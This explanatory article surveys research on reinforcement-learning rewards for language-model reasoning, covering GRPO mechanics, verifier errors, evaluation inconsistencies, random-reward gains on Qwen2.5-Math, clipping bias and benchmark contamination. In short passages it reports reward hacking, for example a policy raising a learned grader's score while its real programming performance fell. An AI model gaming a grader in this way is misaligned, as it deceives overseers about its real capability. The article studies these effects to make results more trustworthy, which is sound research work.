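# Reward signal bias and the comparability of reinforcement-learning results for language model reasoning

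## How reasoning models are trained by reward, and what a reported gain consists of

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution it computes from the text so far. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. One standard way to make such a model is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, something scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when the score comes from an automatic check, such as matching a known answer or running a program against tests.

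*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, traces the term to Tülu 3, a training recipe for open models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) names two milestones, OpenAI's o1 and the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek made the method popular by publishing both the model and the recipe. The paper's most striking result came from R1-Zero, a variant that learned from reward alone, without first imitating worked solutions. Its accuracy on a hard school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

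Hundreds of papers have since reported gains from variations on this recipe. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, warn that such gains are hard to interpret and harder to reproduce, because the effect of the reward is mixed with the effects of the algorithm, the data and the method of sampling answers.

### One turn of the loop

The model being trained is called the policy, and the model as it was before training is the base model. Each turn of the training loop starts with a prompt, such as "How many positive divisors does 360 have?". The policy writes several complete responses, called rollouts. Because it samples tokens at random, the rollouts differ, and some may reach the correct answer, 24, while others do not. A verifier then assigns each rollout a reward. For mathematics, DeepSeek's verifier took the final answer from a fixed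 place in the response, compared it with the stored answer, and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. R1-Zero also received a reward for putting its reasoning between the right tags. The update rule then changes the network, and the next turn begins with new rollouts from the changed policy.

R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 such steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question. The correctness reward did not depend on the reasoning between question and answer. The policy was also never shown a better solution than its own, so this kind of training has nothing to reinforce when the policy never answers a question correctly.

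### From rewards to an update

DeepSeek's update rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. If the verifier pays a group of $G$ rollouts the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

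If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in a rollout shares its advantage, so an error that a correct response later fixed still gets +1.73, and a sound step in a failed attempt gets −0.58. If seven of the eight had been correct, each success would have earned only +0.38 and the one failure −2.65. If all eight had been correct, or all wrong, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

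The advantages then enter an objective, which training tries to make as large as possible. Token $t$ of rollout $i$ contributes the score

$$s_{i,t}=\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

and the objective averages these scores, first over the tokens of each rollout, then over the rollouts in the group, and finally over the prompts:

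$$J(\theta)=\operatorname{mean}_{\text{prompts}}\ \operatorname{mean}_{i}\ \operatorname{mean}_{t}\ s_{i,t}$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's adjustable parameters. The ratio $w_{i,t}$ is the probability that the policy now assigns to token $t$ of rollout $i$, divided by the probability it assigned when it generated that rollout. $J$ increases when this ratio rises for a token with positive advantage or falls for one with negative advantage.

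The clip limits how far this can go in one update. Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, illustrates it with limits of 0.8 and 1.2 ($\varepsilon = 0.2$). A token in one of the two correct rollouts then adds 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08 to the objective once its probability has risen by a fifth, and any further rise adds nothing. For a token in a wrong rollout, lowering the probability stops improving the objective at 0.8 times its old value. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference copy, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

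GRPO's clip comes from an older rule, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO also trains a critic, a second network of about the policy's size that predicts the reward, and computes advantages from its predictions. GRPO uses the group's mean reward in place of those predictions, which saves the memory and compute a second network would need.

Two papers that report using GRPO may have used rather different procedures. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question and set $\beta$ to 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* sampled 16, set $\beta$ to 0.001 and, in the main model's first stage of reinforcement learning, set $\varepsilon$ to 10. Read literally, that value of $\varepsilon$ lets a token's probability grow elevenfold before clipping applies, and it removes the lower limit, since a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to solve mathematics with tools,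 drops the KL term, raises the upper clipping limit and adds a small constant to the denominator of the advantage. Such details can introduce biases separate from errors in the reward.

### What else differs from paper to paper

The largest difference is usually the source of the reward. The reward may come from a rule that compares answers, a test suite that runs the policy's code, or a learned grader, which is another language model that judges the response. It may also come from the policy itself, for instance when the most common answer among its rollouts is treated as correct. DeepSeek kept learned graders out of its reasoning training because it had seen policies exploit them at scale, but it used them to reward helpfulness.

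A reward can also be given either for the final answer (an outcome reward) or for individual reasoning steps (a process reward). *DeepSeekMath* tried both. In the process version, a token's advantage was the sum of the normalised rewards for all steps ending at or after it, so tokens in the same response could have different advantages if, for example, good early steps were followed by a bad one. The process version did better in that experiment, which used a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

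A reported gain also depends on the model being trained. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tabulated the set-ups behind a number of open reasoning models, ten of them trained by reinforcement learning. All ten descend from the 1.5- or 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math, Alibaba's family of mathematics models. Some started from it directly and others from a version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. A finding that held across all ten may therefore not hold for models outside the Qwen family.

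Training data and budgets range even more widely. R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $202,000. Raschka describes a later project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 7,000 examples for $42. The budget also matters within a single run. R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled its maximum response length to 65,536 tokens late in training.

### When the verifier is wrong

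The verifier assigns a proxy reward, which can differ from the true reward, the one the designer intended. In a false positive, the verifier rewards a wrong response. In a false negative, it fails to reward a correct one, for example because the policy wrote "0.5" and the answer key has "1/2". What counts as an error depends on the designer's aim. If the aim is valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through a mistake is also a false positive, as Gupta and Joshi point out.

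If the verifier in the worked example also accepts one of the six wrong rollouts, the mean reward rises to 0.375 and all three rewarded rollouts get +1.29. The update then reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right ones, and the right ones less than before. If the verifier instead rejects one of the two correct rollouts, that rollout gets −0.38, the same as the wrong rollouts, while the other correct one gets +2.65.

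Occasional errors of this kind may average out over thousands of groups. An error that follows a pattern is more dangerous because the policy can learn the pattern. The policy then raises its proxy reward in ways that do not raise the true reward, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek recorded a case in which the reward from its learned helpfulness grader kept rising during training while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell.

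### Benchmarks and metrics

Most of the evidence comes from three sets of mathematics problems. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems at five levels of difficulty. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students with 30 problems a year, all with whole-number answers. AMC, from the American Mathematics Competitions, is easier, and the commonly used 2023 set has 40 problems. One more correct answer therefore raises a score by 0.2 percentage points on MATH-500, 2.5 on AMC and 3.3 on AIME.

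Four metrics turn sampled answers into a score:

- pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct.
- avg@k estimates that same chance by averaging over k samples per problem. DeepSeek used k = 64 for AIME and called the result pass@1.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct.
- maj@k is the accuracy of the most common answer among k samples.

Pass@1, pass@k and maj@k can differ greatly for the same model. If a model solves a problem in a quarter of its attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 25%, and its pass@8 with independent attempts is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%. Its maj@k, which scores the most common answer among k attempts, is near 100% for large k if the wrong answers are widely scattered, but near zero if one wrong answer appears in 40% of attempts. Training can also change one metric without changing another. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning raised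 maj@k but not pass@k.

### Taking "+20 points" apart

A reported gain of 20 points is the trained model's benchmark score minus the base model's, both of which depend on the grader and the sampling settings. The base score, the benchmark, the grader and the settings can each produce an apparent gain even if the model reasons no better.

A low base score makes for a large gain. On MATH-500, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math base model and 73.5% for Oat-Zero, which others had trained from it by reinforcement learning, a gain of 21.8 points. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same base model scored 74.7%. The gain over the base model is real, but Oat-Zero has no advantage over the instruction-tuned model on this benchmark. A base model can also score below its ability because the prompt does not suit it or because a length limit cuts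 its answers short, and training may then do little more than correct these problems.

Benchmarks normally count a missing answer as wrong, so a model can only gain by guessing instead of abstaining. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect on factual questions in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. An ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model left 1,136 questions unanswered, while a counterpart trained by reinforcement learning left 103. On the questions that the compared models all attempted, accuracy was 12.5% for the ordinary model and 10.0% for the counterpart. Reinforcement learning is not the only cause of reduced abstention, since a model trained only to imitate R1's outputs left 102 questions unanswered. The pattern did not hold at DeepSeek's scale, where R1 attempted more questions than its predecessor and also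 did better on the shared ones.

**The grader.** The evaluation grader, the program or model that scores the finished policy, may differ from the verifier used in training, and it also makes errors. Gupta and Joshi report that the method of extracting the final answer can by itself shift scores on the MATH problems by up to 10 points. A policy that has learned to put its answer where the extractor can find it will gain some of those points even if its mathematics has not changed. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran two models through two popular evaluation programs with everything else fixed. One model scored 26.6% on AIME 2024 with both programs, while the second model scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. If the same program serves as verifier and grader, any false positive that the policy learned to trigger in training also counts as progress in the evaluation.

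**The sampling settings.** Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, and top-p cuts off the unlikely ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature alone moved scores by up to 15 points, top-p by up to 8, and a different computing cluster by up to 8. Published evaluations have not agreed on these settings, as a few rows from their table show:

| Model | Started from | Temperature | Token limit | Samples per AIME problem |
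|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.6 | 32,768 | 16 |
| Open-RS3 | R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.6 | 32,768 | 32 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.6 | 32,768 | 5 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.4 | 3,072 | 4 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 | 3,000 | 1 |

The number of samples matters because single runs are noisy. R1-Distill-1.5B, the starting point of the first three models, has a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs on AIME 2024. The difference between two single runs of this model therefore has a standard deviation of about 6.8 points, which falls to about 2.1 if each run is replaced by an average of ten. Practice has improved somewhat. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) runs every benchmark eight times and reports standard deviations, which are below 5 points on AIME and below 0.5 on most of the others. A cruder mismatch is to give the trained model more attempts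 than the base model. Tu and colleagues describe a recurring pattern of reporting pass@k for the trained model and pass@1 or pass@5 for the base model. For the policy above that solves a problem a quarter of the time, comparing eight attempts with one would show a gain of 65 points without any training.

AIME scores also depend on which 30 problems the examiners set, and taking more samples does not remove that variation. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), which documents a Microsoft model, reports AIME scores by year from 1983 to 2025. The scores vary widely, and most models did much worse on the 1994 and 2025 papers. Older problems can also be contaminated, meaning that they or their answers were in the model's training data. Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80% of each problem's text and had them continue it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the correct answer for 58% of MATH-500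 problems but for none from AIME 2025, which is hard to explain unless it had already seen many of the MATH-500 problems. On a contaminated benchmark, training may improve recall rather than reasoning.

R1-Zero's 62-point rise is robust to most of these problems. The score is an average over many samples, and the rise is several times larger than any effect of temperature or hardware that Hochlehnert and colleagues found. But the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model from the same base, scored 39.2% on the same benchmark, so R1-Zero improved on it by 39 points. Contamination is harder to rule out. The base model's data ran to July 2024, months after the AIME 2024 problems became public. DeepSeek's filter removed texts that shared a ten-token sequence with a test problem, but the company concedes that it could not catch paraphrases.

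## Random rewards that raised the scores of Qwen2.5-Math

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about which rollouts are correct, so on average they should not change the policy. The result makes many other papers harder to interpret, because a new reward that raises the same model's accuracy by 20 points may have contributed nothing beyond what random rewards would.

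### Five rewards, one recipe

Every run used GRPO on DeepScaleR, a public set of mathematics problems, for 300 steps. Each step had 64 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt, with a clipping limit of ε = 0.2 and no KL penalty. The base model scored 49.4%. Only the rule for paying out a reward of 1 changed:

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | +29.1 |
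| Majority vote | The base model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | That most common answer, on problems where it is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a LaTeX box, right or wrong | +13.8 |

The incorrect reward can still reinforce useful behaviour. Its labels are wrong answers that the base model gave most often, and Shao and colleagues suggest that many of them are close to correct and follow largely sound reasoning. A rollout must also end in a readable answer to match any label, so the incorrect reward partly works as a format reward.

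The random reward is unrelated to whether an answer is correct. Most of the rewarded rollouts may happen to be correct, but this does not explain the gains, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and so penalises the unrewarded rollouts, most of which would be correct too. The reward probability need not be 0.5, since probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001 eventually gave gains of 15 to 20 points. At 0.001, only about one group in 63 contains any reward, so a typical step learned from a single prompt. At a probability of zero, every advantage is zero, and the model did not change.

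The ranking of the rewards depends on when training stops. At step 150, the model trained on format rewards scored 71.4% and the one trained on random rewards scored 65.0%. By step 300, the model trained on random rewards had the higher score.

The gains also varied by benchmark. On AIME 2024, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points, and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Ten points on AIME is only three problems, so the difference between the two years is weak evidence.

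The choice of model mattered most. The team repeated the experiment on eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved under every reward except, in some cases, the random one. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, stayed roughly flat under spurious rewards and gained substantially only from correct ones. Meta's Llama models gained little or got worse. The scores of models already trained with reinforcement learning barely changed under nearly every reward. The team also retested two published methods, one of which trains on a single example, and again found large gains on Qwen and, with few exceptions, none on other models. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that future work include a spurious reward as a control.

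### Python that nobody runs

The model's answers give the best clue to what changed. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model could not run it. When asked for the distance between two points, for example, it wrote a short program, wrote out the program's output itself (10.816653826391969), and correctly answered 3√13. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for responses without it.

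Most of the rewards pushed the share of code to about 90% within 15 steps. The random reward was slower but reached 95.6%. Correct rewards also raised the share at first, but it fell as the model's plain-language reasoning improved.

The model's switch from prose to code can account for a good part of the gain. In the random-reward run, accuracy on the problems it switched from prose to code rose from 23.9% to 69.0% by step 150, while accuracy on those it had always answered in code fell from 61.2% to 57.8%. If the original accuracies for prose and code had stayed fixed while the share of code rose to 95.6%, the overall score would have reached only about 59.5%, a gain of ten points rather than the actual 21.4. Something else must have improved too, and the team mentions less repetition as one candidate.

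Interventions support a causal role for code. Forcing each response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. When the team gave the format reward only to responses without Python, it stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Under the same restriction, the incorrect reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500 but a smaller gain on AMC and AIME.

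The direction of the switch depends on which approach the model does better. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its responses, but its accuracy was 39.9% with code and 61.5% without. Nearly all of its gain came from abandoning code. Training therefore seems to have moved each Qwen model towards the better of two approaches it already used. This is easy to understand with correct, majority-vote or incorrect rewards, because the better approach receives more reward or at least produces more readable answers. Random rewards are equally likely for both approaches, and the rest of the dispute is about why training on them should favour either one.

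### The clipping argument

In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their paper to make GRPO's clipping term their main explanation for why random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math's scores. They had offered this explanation as a conjecture in the first version.

A random reward is independent of the rollout, so every rollout's advantage is zero on average. Without clipping, the expected update is also zero, because updates that raise a token's probability cancel those that lower it on average.

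Clipping removes some of these pushes. Once a token's ratio $w$ of current to original probability exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, a positive advantage no longer has any effect, but a negative one still lowers the probability. Below $1-\varepsilon$ the negative pushes vanish and the positive ones remain. The expected update is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla J]=\mu\,\mathbb{E}\begin{cases}+\nabla w & \text{if } w<1-\varepsilon\\ \ \ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon\le w\le 1+\varepsilon\\ -\nabla w & \text{if } w>1+\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

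where $\mu$ is the probability of a positive advantage times its average size. In words, clipping pulls a token back whenever chance has carried it out of the permitted band.

That pull would be balanced if probabilities could exceed 1. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. Its probability can never get that high, so the downward pull never acts on it, but the upward pull still does if its probability falls below 0.68. A token with a probability of 0.02 has a band from 0.016 to 0.024, so a random rise of just over 0.004 triggers the downward pull. Over many updates, only tokens that are already likely can drift upwards in probability, so the policy does more of what it already tended to do, which in Qwen2.5-Math includes writing code.

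The ratio $w$ equals 1 at the first update on a fresh batch of rollouts, so clipping has an effect only if the policy is updated several times on the same batch. This experiment made eight updates per batch, because each step produced 1,024 rollouts and each update used 128.

Shao and colleagues tested the idea by disabling clipping in three ways: deleting it from the code, enlarging the update batch, and generating fewer rollouts at a time. None reproduced the steady gain. The two changes to batch size left accuracy roughly unchanged, but they also cut the number of updates to an eighth, so they do not isolate the effect of clipping. Deleting clipping from the code kept the number of updates the same. Results then varied wildly between random seeds, and some runs still reached high accuracy.

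Oertell, Zhan and colleagues looked for the bias in a much simpler setting, the two-armed bandit, a standard toy problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two levers and receives a payout. They made both levers equally good on average, so a sound method should not favour either. GRPO drifted towards whichever lever the starting policy had favoured, while REINFORCE, the oldest and simplest policy-gradient rule, did not. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with four update rules. RLOO and REBEL, which follow the true gradient of expected reward, left performance flat. PPO and GRPO changed it considerably, but GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another.

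The bandit example shows that GRPO's bias is not specific to language or mathematics, but not how large the bias is in a real training run. Besides clipping, GRPO differs from REINFORCE in dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The run that got worse is evidence against the view that the bias reliably reinforces the better habit.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) challenge the clipping explanation more directly in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, arguing that the clipping term is too small to matter. They split a rollout's contribution to the objective into the part that would exist without clipping and the correction that clipping makes. In their runs, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that with a clipping rate of 0.1%, 16 rollouts per prompt and 4,096 tokens per rollout, the unclipped part is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction.

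This bound is weaker than it looks because it compares sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the unclipped part is noise, which largely cancels over many updates, while even a small drift in one direction adds up. If the noise at each update were 17 times the drift, the drift would overtake it after roughly 17², or about 300, updates. A run of 300 steps with eight updates per step has 2,400 updates. The true ratio may be well above 17, and perhaps little of the correction points in a consistent direction, so this calculation does not establish the clipping argument, but it does show that the bound is not enough to rule it out.

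The experiments are harder to dismiss. Chen and colleagues copied the original study's main settings, but used different training software and a different prompt, and repeated the training several times with and without clipping. Accuracy declined in some clipped runs and often improved in unclipped ones. They also tracked the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible responses. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, as the clipping argument predicts, but accuracy could improve in either case.

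Clipping therefore seems to concentrate the policy on the outputs it was already likely to produce. Scores can rise without clipping, as they did in some unclipped runs at both laboratories, and clipping does not guarantee a rise.

### Problems the model had already seen

Another explanation is that the training strengthens a habit of recall. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for contamination by giving a model the first part of a benchmark problem and letting it continue. They checked whether the model reproduced the missing text word for word and whether its continuation contained the correct answer.

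One MATH-500 problem asks for how many integers n > 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. From the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly and went on to solve it. Llama3.1-8B invented a different question about divisors. The table gives the share of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60% of the text:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
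|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Given the same truncated MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly and Llama 2.4%. Tu and colleagues found similar results when they supplied 80% of each problem. Results with that much text need careful interpretation, because the missing end can be a stock phrase that a model can guess. Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems exactly from their first 80%, although it cannot have seen them.

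These figures are hard to explain without contamination. But contamination alone doesn't explain why a model that had seen so many of the problems initially scored only 49.4% on them, less than it scored on the truncated versions. The prompt is part of the reason. The official chat template lowers the base model's score, and Wu's probe left it out. Spurious Rewards also reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without any training.

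To find out whether spurious rewards work without memory, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, a set they call RandomCalculation. Each problem chains up to 20 operations on whole numbers from 0 to 100 and on fractions, squares and cubes made from them. Exact answers often run to many decimals, so a reward of 1 or 0 would almost never pay. For the correct-reward runs they used a graded reward instead, with $a$ the model's answer, $b$ the true one and $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero:

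$$r = 1-0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1)-0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 700 problems of five or ten steps and tested on 300 others. With correct rewards, its performance improved steadily and surpassed the starting model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards produced unstable and at most marginal gains, which faded as the problems grew from five steps to ten. Rewarding only wrong answers made performance collapse.

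This is good evidence that random rewards do not help everywhere. But it is a flawed test of contamination, because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in kind and difficulty, and the model was also trained on them. In long decimal arithmetic, the model may have no better habit for a random reward to reinforce by chance. A cleaner test would keep the original training problems and change only the test problems.

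Wu's group relies on the clipping argument. They argue that on a memorised problem, the tokens of the right answer already have a high probability, so clipping lets them rise further. On the ten-step calculations, they give 0.5 as a typical token probability. The clipping band then runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and clipping does little to raise or lower the token's probability.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside the network. They compared the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that Shao's team had trained on spurious rewards. One of their measures was perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a model. As Qwen trained on incorrect rewards, its perplexity fell on the correct answers to MATH-500 problems but rose on the full texts, which included the questions. For Llama and OLMo, perplexity rose on both.

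They then copied internal activations from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this recovered. Copying the feed-forward blocks, which researchers often describe as a store of facts, recovered more than copying the attention heads. Recovery stayed high through layers 18 to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Yan's group concludes that the middle layers trigger the retrieval of a stored answer and the later layers adapt to it. They could strengthen or weaken the effect on contaminated benchmarks by scaling particular neurons in these layers up or down.

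Yan and colleagues count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This is a weak test of memorisation, because it also counts questions that the model now gets right because it switched to code or put its answer in the right place. Llama is also a poor control, since training with spurious rewards gave it no comparable gain to trace. On LiveMathBench, their uncontaminated control, accuracy rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that this small gain comes from format and from abilities the model already had.

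### Gains on clean puzzles

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind the arithmetic benchmark, found in *Mirage or Method?* that random rewards sometimes help on uncontaminated tasks. Contamination therefore cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic puzzles, using a variant of GRPO called DAPO. Several of their tests come from KOR-Bench, a set of puzzles designed to depend little on prior knowledge. In the partial-prompt probe, neither model family completed any of its Operation puzzles.

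| Test | Qwen: base | Qwen: random | Qwen: correct | Llama: base | Llama: random | Llama: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| Operation | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Counterfactual | 17.2 | 30.8 | 79.6 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 88.8 |
| Cipher | 4.8 | 3.6 | 20.4 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 11.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 45.2 | 32.7 | 62.7 | 38.6 | 32.1 | 49.1 |
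| SynLogic (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | 10.2 | 42.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 21.0 |

Random rewards nearly doubled Qwen's score on the Operation puzzles. They also raised Llama's score on those puzzles by 8.8 points, though they lowered its MATH-500 score by 5.7. Random rewards can therefore raise scores without contamination and outside the Qwen family. However, rewarding format alone raised Llama's Operation score by 8.4 points, so most of its gain may have come from presenting answers properly. This is a less likely explanation for Qwen, which gained 26.4 points from random rewards but only 10.0 from format rewards.

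*Mirage or Method?* argues that the results depend on model–task alignment, which is how well the starting model can already do the task, measured by pass@k. Random rewards, training on a single example and training only on failures can all produce gains when alignment is strong, but they mostly fail when it is weak. Correct rewards work even with weak alignment. This rule fits most of the table, but Qwen gained 8.7 points on SynLogic, where its alignment is weak, and lost 4.4 points under incorrect rewards on the Counterfactual puzzles, where its alignment is strong.

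Readers can apply the rule to other papers. If a base model already solves most problems within a few attempts, success on those problems with a reward that is noisy or easy to produce is poor evidence that the reward would work on harder ones. But the rule only describes when the surprising results occur and doesn't explain how they come about.

### Do stronger models suffer less?

Chen and colleagues offer a possible mechanism. They ask how much reinforcement correct rollouts lose because a random reward produces both false positives and false negatives.

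Suppose $n_c$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group are correct. With a perfect verifier each correct rollout has a reward of 1, which is $1-n_c/G$ above the group's mean, so together they receive $n_c(1-n_c/G)$. (The calculation leaves out the division by the standard deviation.) With a coin toss they receive zero on average. The expected loss is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}$$

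With 16 rollouts, the loss is 4 if eight are correct, 3 if twelve are and 0.94 if fifteen are. The variance shrinks in the same proportion. Chen's group infers that stronger models lose less and train more smoothly, and are therefore more likely to improve.

The formula supports a somewhat weaker claim. It is symmetrical, so a model with one correct rollout in 16 also loses only 0.94. Being stronger reduces the loss only for a model that is already right more than half the time. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right about half the time on MATH-500 at the start, so its loss would be close to the maximum. More importantly, the average push towards correct answers under a coin-toss reward is zero whatever the value of $n_c$, so the formula may explain why strong models come to little harm but not why any model improves by 20 points.

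The experimental evidence is also mixed. A Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved under random rewards about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve. Shao's team did see the 1.5-billion-parameter model improve, though more slowly. Chen and colleagues present the Llama result as evidence that contamination is not the cause, but they also describe that model's base and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500. When Wu and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, it gained only marginally, although it is a stronger model than the base. It may have had little left to gain, but that would mean a model's strength alone does not predict improvement.

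The difficulty of the training problems seems to matter. When Chen's group replaced them with harder ones from past AIME exams, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores fluctuated without improving much, while two stronger models still improved early in training.

### Identical rollouts, different learners

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, ran an experiment directly relevant to Chen's account. They used two copies of OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. The first was saved at the end of pre-training, the long first phase on mostly web text. The second was saved slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of mid-training, which uses more selective and task-focused data.

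Mao's team had each copy generate rollouts, attached random rewards to them, and then trained both copies on both sets. Within each set the two learners saw exactly the same responses with exactly the same rewards. The number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward was therefore identical. The test consisted of newly generated arithmetic word problems in the style of a grade-school benchmark, which rules out leaked test questions. Each row summarises 16 runs:

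| Rollouts from | Learner | Start | Mean gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pre-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training copy gained more from either set. The share of wrongly rewarded answers cannot explain that, so something about the learner must. Mao and colleagues call it reachability: how far a model can get from its current state with a given kind and amount of training. For random rewards they define it as an expected gain,

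$$\Delta_{\text{rand}}(\theta_0)=\mathbb{E}_U\big[J(\mathcal{A}_{\text{rand},B}(\theta_0;U))\big]-J(\theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $J$ its score, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{rand},B}$ the random-reward training with budget $B$, and $U$ the luck of the run.

The definition averages over chance variation between runs, and the average gains are much smaller than those of the best runs. In the table's second row, the best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, a gain of 66.5 points. That run alone accounts for 4.2 of the 4.5 points of mean gain across 16 runs, and the other 15 gained about 0.4 points each on average. Picking the best run by its test score also reintroduces information about correctness, because the score depends on which answers are correct.

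Ordinary training, in which each copy generated its own rollouts during training, gave equally uneven results. The same mid-training copy gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, but most of the gain came from four runs that ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve copies from mid-training, the mean change under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three copies gained more than 10 points. This variation may be why Shao's team saw little effect in the finished OLMo2-7B. Correct rewards were far more dependable, raising the copy from the end of pre-training by an average of 79.5 points, compared with 4.3 for random rewards.

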